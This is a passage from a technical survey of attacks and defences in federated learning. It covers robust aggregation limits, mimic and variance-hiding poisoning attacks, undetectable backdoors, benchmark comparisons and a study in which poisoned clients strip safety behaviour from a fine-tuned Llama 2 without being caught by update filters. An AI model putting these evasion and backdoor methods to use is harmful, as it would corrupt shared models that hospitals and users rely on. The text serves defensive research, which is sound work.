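There is a problem with $\zeta^2$ itself, which Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, pointed out. Suppose one client's gradient is $w$ and another's is always 0, which can happen in ordinary least-squares regression. The average squared distance from their mean is $w^2/4$. It grows without limit as $w$ does, so no finite $\zeta^2$ covers every model. Allouah and colleagues therefore let the permitted spread grow with the overall gradient:

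$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{H}} \|\nabla F_k(w) - \nabla F(w)\|^2 \le \zeta^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla F(w)\|^2$$

With this definition, the unavoidable excess loss is proportional to

$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{1 - (2 + B^2)\,\delta}$$

The denominator reaches zero when $\delta = 1/(2 + B^2)$, and no method can guarantee anything once the fraction of malicious clients reaches that value. This limit is the familiar one half when $B$ is zero and falls to a quarter when $B^2$ is 2.

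Allouah and colleagues saw something like this in practice when they trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and between one and nine attackers that flipped the signs of their gradients. They tested Krum, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median, each after a step that blends every update with its nearest neighbours. With all four, training failed to converge once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients. Even this crude attack succeeded against an honest majority, so the honest-majority condition claimed for many defences is too optimistic for clients this different.

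### When one model fits every client

The lower bound can be avoided when $\zeta^2$ is zero in the last definition, so that only the term with $B^2$ remains. The overall gradient is zero at the best model, so every honest client's gradient must be zero there too, and that one model suits all of them perfectly. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach this model despite the attackers if $B^2$ is small enough. Near the end of training, honest updates shrink to almost zero, so an attacker must either shrink its own updates or stand out.

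This would help the referral centre, whose patients are unusual but correctly labelled. A large enough network can learn to recognise both the rare disease and ordinary pneumonia, and once it does, the centre's updates shrink because there is nothing left to correct. The client that labels pneumonia as the rare disease keeps sending large updates, because its labels contradict those on the other hospitals' pneumonia scans. The two clients' updates therefore look alike early in training but differ later.

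Karimireddy and colleagues think that one model can typically fit every client if it has far more parameters than the data require. When they widened their digit classifier, the measured $B^2$ fell, as they had predicted. However, their theorem requires $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ depends on the aggregation rule and is at least 16 in their analysis of the geometric median. With one attacker among twenty clients, $B^2$ would have to be below about 0.02, so a typical honest gradient could differ from the mean by only 14 per cent of the mean's length. They reply that one can always choose a smaller $B^2$ and a larger $\zeta^2$, but a positive $\zeta^2$ brings back the error that a model fitting every client was supposed to remove. The results of Allouah and colleagues suggest that the true limit is much looser, because for one attacker in twenty they rule out success only when $B^2$ is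 18 or more.

A more serious obstacle is that honest people disagree. Two radiologists may label the same scan differently. One person types "see you" and continues with "tomorrow", another with "later", and no keyboard model can give both continuations a probability of one. Some gradients therefore never reach zero, however large the network is, and neither does any random noise that clients add for privacy. So I expect the escape to work best when a few institutions agree on labelling rules and train a large model until it fits their data almost perfectly, conditions that a million phones are unlikely to meet.

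### Attackers that copy an honest client

Differences among honest clients can reduce a robust rule's accuracy even when there is no attacker. In the digit test described earlier, the coordinate-wise median scored 80.36 per cent, against 98.75 for averaging. When Karimireddy and colleagues distributed the digits among clients at random, the median scored 97.72. The most common digit had 500 times as many examples as the rarest, and the two most common made up about three quarters of the images, so a model could score around 80 per cent while ignoring most of the ten digits. The robust rules did roughly this, learning only the two or three most common digits.

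An attacker can make such an imbalance worse with what Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack, in which every malicious client copies the update of the same honest client. Each copy is identical to an honest update, so inspecting its contents cannot reveal a fault. But if 5 of 25 clients copy a sixth, that client's data count for 6/25 of the average, instead of the 1/20 they would count for among the 20 honest clients alone. The effect on Krum is even worse, because Krum favours updates with close neighbours, and each of the six identical updates has five neighbours at distance zero.

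The table shows the accuracy of a digit classifier under this attack when all ten digits are equally common. The last column shows the accuracy with bucketing, a remedy explained below.

| Rule | Similar data | Heterogeneous data | Heterogeneous data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 93.20 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 90.36 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
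| Geometric median | 92.92 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 93.16 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

Averaging, the only rule with no protection, did best in every column. The copying was harmful mainly because the other rules let a well-supported update displace the rest.

A server could look for duplicates, as FoolsGold does, but FoolsGold would reduce the weight of the copied client along with its copies, so an honest hospital would lose its influence on the model. Attackers could also add a little noise to make the copies less obvious.

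The experiment assumes that attackers can see honest clients' updates, which is a strong assumption when each client sends its update privately to the server. But an attacker with one genuine dataset wouldn't need to see other clients' updates. It could register several fake clients and send the same honest update from all of them.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to mix the updates before applying a robust rule. Each round, the server shuffles the clients, divides them into new buckets of $s$, averages the updates in each bucket, and gives those averages to Krum, a median or another rule.

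Averaging updates in buckets of $s$ reduces the expected squared distance between honest inputs to the aggregation rule from $\rho^2$ to about $\rho^2/s$. An unusual client can also influence the result through its bucket, even if the rule would have rejected its update alone. In the test with rare digits and no attackers, buckets of two raised the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median by 15 points to 95.59 per cent, the geometric median by 15 points to 97.34, and Krum by 3 points to 93.27.

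The drawback of bucketing is that one attacker spoils a whole bucket. Five attackers among 25 clients are 20 per cent. Buckets of two make 13 buckets, and if the attackers land in different ones, they spoil 38 per cent of them. With buckets of five, they could spoil all five. The theory therefore limits the bucket size to the share of attackers that the rule can tolerate, divided by the share actually present. The medians tolerate just under a half, which allows buckets of two here. Krum, in this analysis, tolerates just under a quarter, which allows only buckets of one, or no bucketing. Buckets of two still helped Krum in the experiment, but without a guarantee, and its result of 53 per cent was still poor.

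Bucketing doesn't overcome the limit set by the two-worlds argument either. It reduces the error of these rules to the order of $\delta\rho^2$, which is about as low as the argument allows, but it doesn't reveal whether an unusual update in a bucket came from a specialist or an attacker.

### Hiding inside honest variation

Attackers don't have to copy anyone if honest updates vary enough to hide a small change. Suppose an update has a million coordinates, and in each of them honest values vary independently around the mean with a standard deviation of 1. An honest update's distance from the mean is then about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$. An attacker takes such an update and shifts every coordinate by 0.1, in whichever direction serves its purpose. The distance becomes

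$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times (1 + 0.1^2)} \approx 1{,}005$$

The shift has a length of 100, but because it is nearly perpendicular to the random variation, it adds only half a per cent to the total distance. A server could notice this in the idealised example, because independent variation in a million coordinates would keep honest distances within a few units of 1,000. But distances vary far more among real clients, which have different amounts of data and take different numbers of steps. An attacker could also shrink the random part of its update slightly to bring the distance back to 1,000.

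Small shifts matter because they add up. If 5 of 25 clients agree on the shift, they move the average by 0.02 in each coordinate. Random variation in the average is ten times as large, at 0.2, but it points a different way each round. After 100 rounds, the shifts total 2 and the random variation has also accumulated to about 2. After 10,000 rounds, the upper end of the range for phone models, the shifts total 200 and the random variation about 20.

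In 2019, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg designed an attack based on this principle. In the version that Karimireddy and colleagues tested, the attackers estimate the honest mean and standard deviation, and all send the mean minus a small multiple of the standard deviation, about 0.25 with 5 attackers among 25 clients. If honest values follow a bell curve, about 40 per cent of them lie further from the mean on the same side, so the attackers' values look unremarkable in every coordinate. Because the attackers' updates have no random part, they are also closer to the mean than honest ones (250 away in the example above, instead of 1,000), so a rule that favours closeness will tend to favour them.

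Attackers have more room to hide when honest updates vary more, and heterogeneous data increase that variation considerably. Karimireddy and colleagues reduce it in two ways. Each client sends momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, which smooths out the randomness in its own sampling. Bucketing then reduces the differences between clients. Momentum alone wasn't enough on heterogeneous data.

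A server with a long memory could look for clients that always push the same way. So does the referral centre.

### Whether an update identifies its data

The server might be able to identify a client's training data from an update if only one dataset could have produced it. This is sometimes possible for a single example. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, prove that in a fully connected classifier, two different examples with ordinary one-class labels never give the same gradient. This agrees with the division trick described earlier, which recovers the example.

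Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, studied how a company could prove that it had removed someone's records from a trained model. They showed that the company could find other records that would have produced nearly the same training step, log those instead, and claim that it had never used the originals, which is called data forging. Their method draws many batches from the remaining data and keeps the one whose update is closest to the original. They also proved that if the full and remaining datasets come from the same distribution, a match within any positive tolerance becomes almost certain as the batches grow.

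Suliman and colleagues replied that producing nearly the same update isn't enough to pass an audit. An auditor who recomputes a training step gets a slightly different answer each time, because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders. The largest such discrepancy they found at standard precision was about one millionth. When forgers had to replace a whole batch, their error was at least 10,000 times the largest discrepancy, or 100 times with the least precise number format. When they had to replace only one example in a large batch, some errors were close to the size of the discrepancies, while others were almost five orders of magnitude larger, depending on the example and the stage of training.

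The auditor has to choose the tolerance carefully. For one small network, recomputing on the same processor gave discrepancies of about $10^{-8}$, but recomputing on another model of processor gave discrepancies of as much as $10^{-6}$. An auditor who set the limit at $10^{-8}$ would therefore reject some honest logs. Baluta and colleagues had argued for a limit of zero, which is possible only if the auditor uses the original hardware and software.

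Exact forgeries do exist on paper. Suliman and colleagues prove that if a network has $d$ inputs and $d_1$ units in its first layer, and the batch holds $b$ examples, then infinitely many other batches give exactly the same gradient whenever

$$d\,b > d_1(d + b)$$

For digit images with 784 pixels and a first layer of 100 units, a batch of 115 is enough. However, the alternative inputs can be any real numbers, so they may not be valid images. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find valid ones and suspect that none exists. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) reaches a similar view by proving that the share of possible data that works as a forgery shrinks toward zero as the tolerance tightens.

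These replies are reassuring for an auditor, who has the training log and can rerun each step. They are much less useful to a server that has only the update, because it has no claimed batch to check. Even if an update identified its data, the server wouldn't know whether the labels were correct.

### Poisoned data that justify an attack

FedREDefense, described in the previous section, checks whether some dataset could have produced an update. An attacker would pass that test if it could find real training data that did the same harm as a made-up gradient. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that under certain conditions such data always exist.

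Suppose an attacker's invented gradients converge to a fixed value and pull the shared model to some target. The attacker could get the same result by pretending, in every round, to have one particular local model. It could then obtain that local model honestly, by labelling a large number of examples with it and training on them. The shared model would end up as close to the target as the attacker likes, and the attacker could hand over its entire dataset and prove that it did every calculation correctly.

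The theorem assumes that:

- each client's loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys;
- the system is personalised, so each client keeps its own model and a penalty ties it to the shared one;
- a client with enough consistent data always ends up with the model that fits those data, whatever others do;
- the learning rate is constant and the invented gradients converge.

Linear and logistic regression meet the third condition. Deep networks generally don't, because many different parameter settings compute the same function. The theory still applies to a deep network if clients train only the last layer and the attacker can produce inputs with any internal representation it needs.

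Farhadkhani and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on a linear digit classifier. Ten honest clients held 6,000 images each, and one attacker wanted the model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded with 2,000 poisoned images, about 3.3 per cent as many as the honest clients had. Those images had pixel values outside the normal range, which a check of the data would catch, but a server that receives only updates cannot make that check. A version with valid pixel values also worked, though it needed many more images. The system used a penalty on the squared distance between models to keep them close together. When the researchers used the unsquared distance instead, the gradient attack failed, for much the same reason that a geometric median resists outliers better than a mean.

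Because of the equivalence, the heterogeneity bound also applies to data poisoning. With 5 poisoners among 25 clients, no algorithm in this setting can guarantee a shared model closer to the honest average than a quarter of the largest distance between two honest clients' preferred models. This limit holds however much data the honest clients supply.

For deep networks the evidence is newer and less general. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024) start from a harmful gradient and use gradient inversion to find data points that produce it. In a worst-case setting, poisoning as little as 1 per cent of the training points reduced a neural network to random guessing. The common finding that averaging dilutes poisoned data until they hardly matter concerns attackers who mislabel whatever examples are at hand. Designing the examples to imitate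 a chosen gradient can make the attack stronger.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that in some settings a defender cannot find a backdoor even in the finished model, with unlimited access to it.

One backdoor construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, which is believed to be computationally infeasible. This construction works for any model, but someone who can inspect the model's internals might notice the added signature check.

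The second construction applies to certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a defender who has the architecture, the weights and the training data can't tell the resulting model from an honest one, again under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Neither result was designed for federated learning. Both assume that a customer hands all of the training to one untrustworthy contractor. In federated learning, a malicious client controls only one contribution among many, and other clients' updates may disrupt a delicate backdoor before training ends. The second result also doesn't cover ordinary deep networks. Still, the work shows that no search for backdoors, however thorough, can guarantee in general that a model has none. Backdoors might still be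 removable, and clipping, for example, weakens some of them without identifying the malicious clients.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

A backdoor can also be hard to find because honest clients have no data like the input that triggers it. The attackers in the example near the start, who labelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, relied on this.

If one client in 30 tries to plant a backdoor by labeling ordinary airplanes as trucks, and the other 29 have correctly labeled airplanes, their updates counteract the backdoor in every round. The attacker needs a large update to overcome them, and a large update is conspicuous. If the attacker instead chooses a kind of image that none of the other 29 has, their losses don't depend directly on how the model classifies it. Training on other images changes shared parameters and may still undo the backdoor, but only by accident, so a small malicious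 update may be enough.

An attacker might add six rare, falsely labeled examples to 594 honest ones. This changes the dataset's label frequencies by only about one percentage point, which would give DeepSight little evidence of an attack. Once the model confidently gives the false answer, its predictions match the six false labels, so those examples contribute almost nothing to the update. The attacker's later updates are then close to those of an honest client with the same 594 examples.

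The exception to the lower bound does not rule out rare-input backdoors either. It guarantees a model that fits every honest client's data, but even a model that fits perfectly can have a backdoor, because honest clients' losses do not measure its behavior on inputs that none of them holds. Large networks are more likely to achieve a perfect fit, but their behavior on other inputs is also less constrained. Karimireddy and colleagues left targeted backdoors as an open problem and measured only overall accuracy.

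A backdoor triggered by a very rare input is less useful to the attacker because it works only when that input appears. In a photo app, it may be nearly worthless. In the hospital consortium, a backdoor tied to scans from one uncommon machine could go unnoticed until a hospital bought that machine.

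## How well update-only defences perform in tests

The two-worlds argument describes a worst case, so it doesn't show how often defences fail in practice or how many honest clients they exclude. Researchers estimate both by dividing a public dataset among simulated clients, making some of them malicious, and training a model with each defence in turn. The results depend heavily on the details of the setup, and people who propose a defence usually choose the attacks it is tested against.

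### One benchmark for seventeen defences

Zhang and colleagues built the FLPoison benchmark to compare defences under the same conditions. They tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They repeated each combination with single gradients and with longer local training, and with data that was similar or heterogeneous across clients, for 2,040 settings in total. In the heterogeneous settings, each client had a random, uneven mix of labels. Every client took part in every round. The MNIST tests appear to have had 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, and the CIFAR-10 tests 20 clients, 4 of them malicious.

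The MNIST tests used an extreme malicious share of 48 per cent, which puts Krum just outside the conditions it was designed for. Krum's guarantee requires $K > 2f + 2$, where $K$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of attackers. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, both sides equal 50.

The table shows results for ten of the defences and plain averaging. The accuracy columns give averages for the model-poisoning tests across both datasets and both kinds of training. The last two columns show how often data poisoning, mostly backdoors, produced the answer the attacker wanted, so lower is better. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards the updates that lie furthest along it.

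| Defence | Accuracy, similar data (%) | Accuracy, heterogeneous data (%) | Attack success, MNIST (%) | Attack success, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 84 | 80 | 19 | 46 |
| DnC | 86 | 67 | 53 | 18 |
| Norm clipping | about 77 | about 66 | 76 | 55 |
| FLAME | 83 | 61 | 22 | 18 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80 | 61 | 42 | 55 |
| Centred clipping | 72 | 57 | 74 | 60 |
| Geometric median | 71 | 56 | 63 | 52 |
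| Plain averaging | 67 | 53 | 77 | 58 |
| Trimmed mean | 69 | 52 | 69 | 62 |
| Krum | 70 | 48 | 29 | 9 |
| Bucketing with Krum | 48 | 31 | 81 | 63 |

The accuracy figures seem to include the runs with no attack, since the paper's tables are consistent only if those runs are counted. The figures therefore slightly overstate accuracy under attack.

On heterogeneous data, FLTrust was the most accurate defence at 80 per cent, about 13 points ahead of the best update-only defences, DnC and norm clipping. But FLTrust is not an update-only defence, because its server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and trusts clients whose updates point the same way as its own update. In FLPoison, that dataset had the same distribution as the clients' data, which is a generous assumption. Without attacks, the defences also averaged only about 80 per cent, because even a model that wasn't attacked classified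 only about 70 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

*GuardFed* (2025) describes the same pattern in the wider literature, where defences that test updates on clean data held by the server tend to be more resilient than purely statistical ones. However, Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) warn in *KeTS* that FLTrust also weakens when clients differ greatly, because the server's dataset is then unlike most clients' data. FLTrust's lead may therefore be smaller in a real consortium than in the benchmark.

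Krum did worse on heterogeneous data than plain averaging, which includes no defence. Bucketing did worst of all, although it improved Krum in the tests by Karimireddy and colleagues. The large number of attackers probably explains much of bucketing's poor result. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, about 73 per cent of even the smallest buckets, randomly chosen pairs, would contain at least one attacker.

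The ranking changes completely for data poisoning, with Krum among the best defences and norm clipping hardly helping. Sun and colleagues had more success using clipping against backdoors, but their bound suited the task. FLAME was the most consistent update-only defence across the four columns, though it lost more than 20 points when the data became heterogeneous.

Results from some attacks confirm that variation among honest updates makes malicious ones harder to detect. In the Min-Max attack, malicious clients push their updates as far as they can in a harmful direction while keeping them no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. When clients sent single gradients on MNIST, average accuracy across the defences under this attack was 87.2 per cent with similar data and 27.6 per cent with heterogeneous data. The effect was much smaller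 on CIFAR-10 with longer local training, where accuracy fell from 73.9 to 71.7 per cent. Only a fifth of the clients were malicious in those tests, so it is hard to tell whether the dataset or the number of attackers explains the smaller drop.

On CIFAR-10, crude attacks such as random noise and sign-flipping did more damage on average than the subtler Min-Max attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that accepting too many constraints to avoid detection makes an attack less effective. A simple defence that stops only crude attacks can therefore improve average results considerably and still fail against a careful attacker.

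In the same benchmark, FoolsGold produced errors in every CIFAR-10 test because its settings didn't suit the task. Krum and the two medians took 15 to 53 times as long as averaging. DeepSight, which runs each client's model on thousands of random inputs, took about 1.7 million times as long as averaging.

### Newer defences and the attacks they faced

Papers on several newer defences report much better results on heterogeneous data. Lyu and colleagues tested their defence, GeminiGuard, on five kinds of heterogeneity, including differences in clients' labels, amounts of data and levels of image noise. They simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and sampled ten per round. In the hardest label setting, where each client had only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a backdoor called Neurotoxin succeeded 52.1 per cent of the time against FLAME and 0.25 per cent against GeminiGuard. Across all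 their main backdoor tests, the success rate against GeminiGuard never rose much above 1 per cent.

GeminiGuard isn't update-only either, because the server needs real examples to compare the models' hidden layers, but about 50 are enough. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 examples with images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, the success rate of the strongest recent backdoor stayed below 1 per cent.

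*FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) also relies on data held by the server, using 250 images for most attacks and 500 for backdoors. The server trains its own model, then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on that model's internal responses. It treats a client as suspicious if the autoencoder reconstructs the responses of the client's model badly. The server accepts clients in order of increasing reconstruction error until it reaches a large gap between one client's error and the next. In tests on two simple image datasets with 30 per cent of clients malicious, FL-CLEANER caught every attacker in four kinds of untargeted attack and excluded no honest clients. With no attackers present, it excluded fewer than 1 per cent of clients.

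There is less evidence on backdoors. The backdoor worked against an undefended model in only two of the four tests. In the other two, the undefended success rates were 9.1 and 6.1 per cent, no better than chance with ten classes, so there was little to defend against. One of the two working backdoors also reduced ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits to 21.2 per cent, which would have exposed it immediately.

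An adaptive attack is a much harder test. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) gives a general method in which the attacker searches for the update that raises the model's loss most while still passing the defence's acceptance test. In its experiments, where clients also added noise for privacy, these attacks consistently did more damage than standard ones.

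Lyu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on their defence, GeminiGuard. The attack trained the backdoor while keeping the malicious update and its hidden-layer responses close to the honest average. The backdoor worked well without GeminiGuard but much less well with it. This is useful evidence, but an independent attacker might do better, because the same team developed the attack and the defence, and the attack imitated the average honest client instead of searching directly for an update that GeminiGuard would accept.

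Ben Ghali and colleagues assume an attacker who knows which defence the server uses, but their attacks were all fixed in advance and didn't use that knowledge. The gap rule seems an obvious target. The permitted gap is 30 per cent of the distance between the smallest and largest errors in the round, so one update with a very large error would widen the gap allowed between the others. It is an open question whether a second, subtler attacker could then get through.

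GShield, by Sameera and colleagues, and KeTS, by Gangwal and colleagues, need no server data. GShield has not yet been tested against an adaptive attack. KeTS compares each client's update only with the same client's previous one. It reduces trust when the direction or size changes and removes all trust when the two updates point more than 90 degrees apart. Gangwal and colleagues report that KeTS beat the best of four existing defences, including FLTrust, by an average of more than 24 per cent on handwritten digits and 14 per cent on clothing images. The test was demanding because attackers could see every honest update, but the six main attacks targeted other aggregation rules or no particular rule. An attacker who knew about KeTS could send updates that point in the same direction every round, and FLDetector's failures show that some attackers send steadier updates than honest clients do.

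These claims are also hard to compare. In FLPoison's data-poisoning tests on heterogeneous handwritten digits, models trained with FLAME averaged 88.5 per cent accuracy with single gradients and 96.8 per cent with longer local training. In one of Ben Ghali and colleagues' tests on the same digits, FLAME's accuracy was 9.8 per cent, about the same as guessing. The two studies used different attacks, numbers of clients and divisions of the data. Raj P V and colleagues complain in their 2026 survey that such inconsistencies make it hard to judge which defences would work in real life. Beating FLAME is therefore weak evidence for a new defence unless FLAME performed reasonably in the same test.

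### When most alarms are false

Suppose a server uses a detector that catches 95 per cent of malicious clients and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. If 1 per cent of 10,000 clients are malicious, the detector flags 95 of the 100 attackers and 495 of the 9,900 honest clients. Only 95 of the 590 flagged clients, about 16 per cent, are malicious. In general, if $p$ is the share of clients that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged clients that are malicious is

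$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,a} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16$$

The same detector looks good in a typical simulation. If 20 per cent of clients were malicious, as in the tests of GeminiGuard, 83 per cent of the detector's alarms would be correct, compared with only about one in 500 if 0.01 per cent of clients were malicious.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few attackers. If 1 per cent of clients were malicious and a detector caught them all but also flagged 1 per cent of honest clients, roughly FL-CLEANER's worst case, about half the clients it flagged would be honest.

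A server could also wait for a second alarm before excluding a client. If a client's false alarms are independent from round to round, requiring two alarms in a row raises the share of correct exclusions from 16 to 78 per cent. But the referral centre's false alarms wouldn't be independent, because its patients are unusual in every round. If the same 5 per cent of honest clients trigger the alarm each time, the server still excludes all of them, and the share stays at about 15 per cent.

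Some direct evidence suggests that unusual clients suffer most. Ben Ghali and colleagues examined FedCAM, the predecessor of FL-CLEANER, and found that the clients with the most distinctive data often had errors similar to the attackers'. FedCAM and a related detector reject every client whose error is above the average, so they exclude almost half of the clients when nobody is attacking. Ben Ghali and colleagues also think FLAME had poor accuracy in their tests because it excluded honest clients.

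Update-only defences can greatly reduce accuracy even without an attack. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on heterogeneous data from 1,000 clients. It reached 86.6 per cent accuracy with plain averaging but 46.9 per cent with Krum. Several other rules reduced accuracy little or not at all: norm clipping and the trimmed mean matched averaging, Multi-Krum reached 86.2 per cent, and the coordinate-wise median reached 84.2 per cent.

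These averages can still hide damage to a minority. A model that never recognises the referral centre's rare disease may lose only a few points of overall accuracy. Similarly, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent could mean that the defence wrongly flags a different hospital each round or the referral centre every time. To measure the harm properly, researchers would have to report which honest clients a defence excludes and how well the final model works on those clients' data.

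### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research on poisoning assumes attackers have implausible resources. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 per cent of the clients, a common assumption, would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1 per cent of clients a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device and altering its software.

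Even 0.01 per cent of a billion phones is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of about $25 each. The attacker would also have to evade security software and keep up with frequent changes to the training program. Anyone with that much control over that many phones could probably make more money from stolen passwords or advertising fraud.

Selecting phones at random weakens the attack further. If 0.01 per cent of phones are compromised and the server picks 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised phone.

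Under these limits, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured how far untargeted attacks, including stronger ones of their own design, reduced accuracy when the server used plain averaging:

| Dataset | No attack (%) | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients (%) | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Small photographs | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

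The paper concludes that plain averaging is highly robust. That seems too generous for model poisoning, which lowered accuracy on handwritten characters by 10 percentage points with one compromised client in 10,000. The same paper describes a smaller fall, from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent, as significant for a commercial service.

The case for simple defences is stronger. With robust aggregation and 1 per cent of clients compromised, accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent in most settings, and norm clipping protected the model as well as more elaborate rules did. Limiting how many examples each client may use was also very effective against data poisoning. A data-poisoning attacker leaves the training program intact, so the program can enforce this limit.

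Zhang and colleagues object that these tests use few malicious clients, which leaves the effect of larger groups unclear. This is fair, but it matters only if larger groups are realistic, and FLPoison's tests with 24 attackers among 50 clients don't show that they are. Zhang and colleagues also say the tests cover only model poisoning, which is mistaken, since Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning too.

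A more serious limitation is that Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in their next-word predictor with 0.01 per cent of clients. The server in that test used averaging, so clipping might have stopped the attack, but the untargeted results don't show whether it would have. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the service provider blocks fake accounts. If it doesn't, an attacker can increase its share of clients without buying phones. Two of the study's four researchers worked at Google, so they knew such systems unusually well, but their employer had an interest in the findings.

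The percentages for phones don't apply to a consortium of twenty hospitals, where a single malicious client is 5 per cent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning was completely ineffective among small groups of institutions. They also think model poisoning is unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. But they measured overall accuracy, which can hide a model's failure on a whole class, as it did with the relabelled dogs in the tests by Tolpegin and colleagues. Contracts may deter a hospital from cheating, but they don't prevent intruders from compromising its computers or a faulty program from swapping two labels.

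For phones, the evidence supports clipping as the first defence against untargeted attacks. It takes little computation and excludes nobody, whereas more elaborate filters would mostly produce false alarms at these attack rates. Consortia have fewer clients to check, and a single malicious member can do them more harm, but they also lose more by excluding an honest one.

### Fine-tuning language models

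Organisations also use federated learning to fine-tune language models on instructions and answers that they don't want to share. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested a form of data poisoning in which some clients train on harmful requests paired with answers that comply.

The tests used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a small and old model by today's standards. Seven honest clients and three malicious ones each had 500 examples, and the server sampled three clients per round for 100 rounds. Clients sent LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model, instead of changes to the whole model. Ye and colleagues gave the final model a standard set of harmful requests and had a separate language model judge whether its answers were safe.

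When the honest clients trained on ordinary chatbot conversations and nobody attacked, 66.2 per cent of the model's answers were safe. With three malicious clients using automatically generated examples, this fell to 11.4 per cent. The model remained just as helpful on ordinary questions, so a test of general ability wouldn't have revealed the attack.

Ye and colleagues tested six defences that filter or reweight updates, including the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, DnC and FoolsGold. Krum did best in this case, raising the share of safe answers to 16.7 per cent, while two others lowered it slightly. The paper's summary gives the largest improvement from any of the six as 4 percentage points, but its results include somewhat larger ones. On a cruder measure, which looks for typical refusal phrases, DnC raised safety from 30.6 to 45.6 per cent in one setting, still far below the 79.0 per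 cent reached without an attack.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a similarity between honest and malicious training. Both teach the model to answer questions directly and in detail, but malicious clients train it to do so for harmful questions. In a further test with six honest and four malicious clients, comparing the similarity of their updates revealed no separate groups. Krum gave two honest clients no weight, while some malicious clients kept theirs.

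The main tests were unusually hard on the filters, however. If the server picks three clients at random from seven honest and three malicious ones, attackers are the majority in about 18 per cent of rounds, and most of these defences assume an honest majority. With only three updates, Krum's guarantee doesn't cover even one attacker. But Krum and DnC did little better when Ye and colleagues increased the number of clients to 50 and 100. This result and the missing groups suggest that small samples weren't the only problem.

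The distance between two LoRA adapters doesn't reliably measure the difference between their effects on the model. An adapter changes a weight matrix by the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and for any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size, $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ have the same product. Two clients can therefore make identical changes to the model while sending matrices that are far apart. This problem should be small among honest clients, because they start each round from the same adapter, but an attacker can choose different matrices with the same product.

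Ye and colleagues had much more success repairing the finished model. The server generated 1,000 examples of helpful answers and polite refusals, using another language model, and trained the shared model on them for 500 steps. In the test where the attack had reduced safe answers to 11.4 per cent, the repair raised them to 83.1 per cent, higher than without an attack. The server doesn't need to identify any malicious client, but it does need to know which behaviour the attackers damaged, so the repair might leave a backdoor in place if nobody had thought to include its trigger in the examples.

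## Checking updates that the server cannot read

The defences described so far require the server to read each client's update, and secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum. A consortium worried about reconstruction attacks has good reason to use secure aggregation, but then needs another way to catch a malicious member. Cryptographers have devised several methods, all of which require more computation, additional trust or some loss of privacy. The most practical ones restore only the simplest checks.

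### How the masks cancel

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, hide each update behind random numbers that disappear when the server adds everything up. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random vector, called a mask. One of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If $x_u$ is client $u$'s update and $s_{u,v}$ is the mask that clients $u$ and $v$ share (with $u < v$), client $u$ sends

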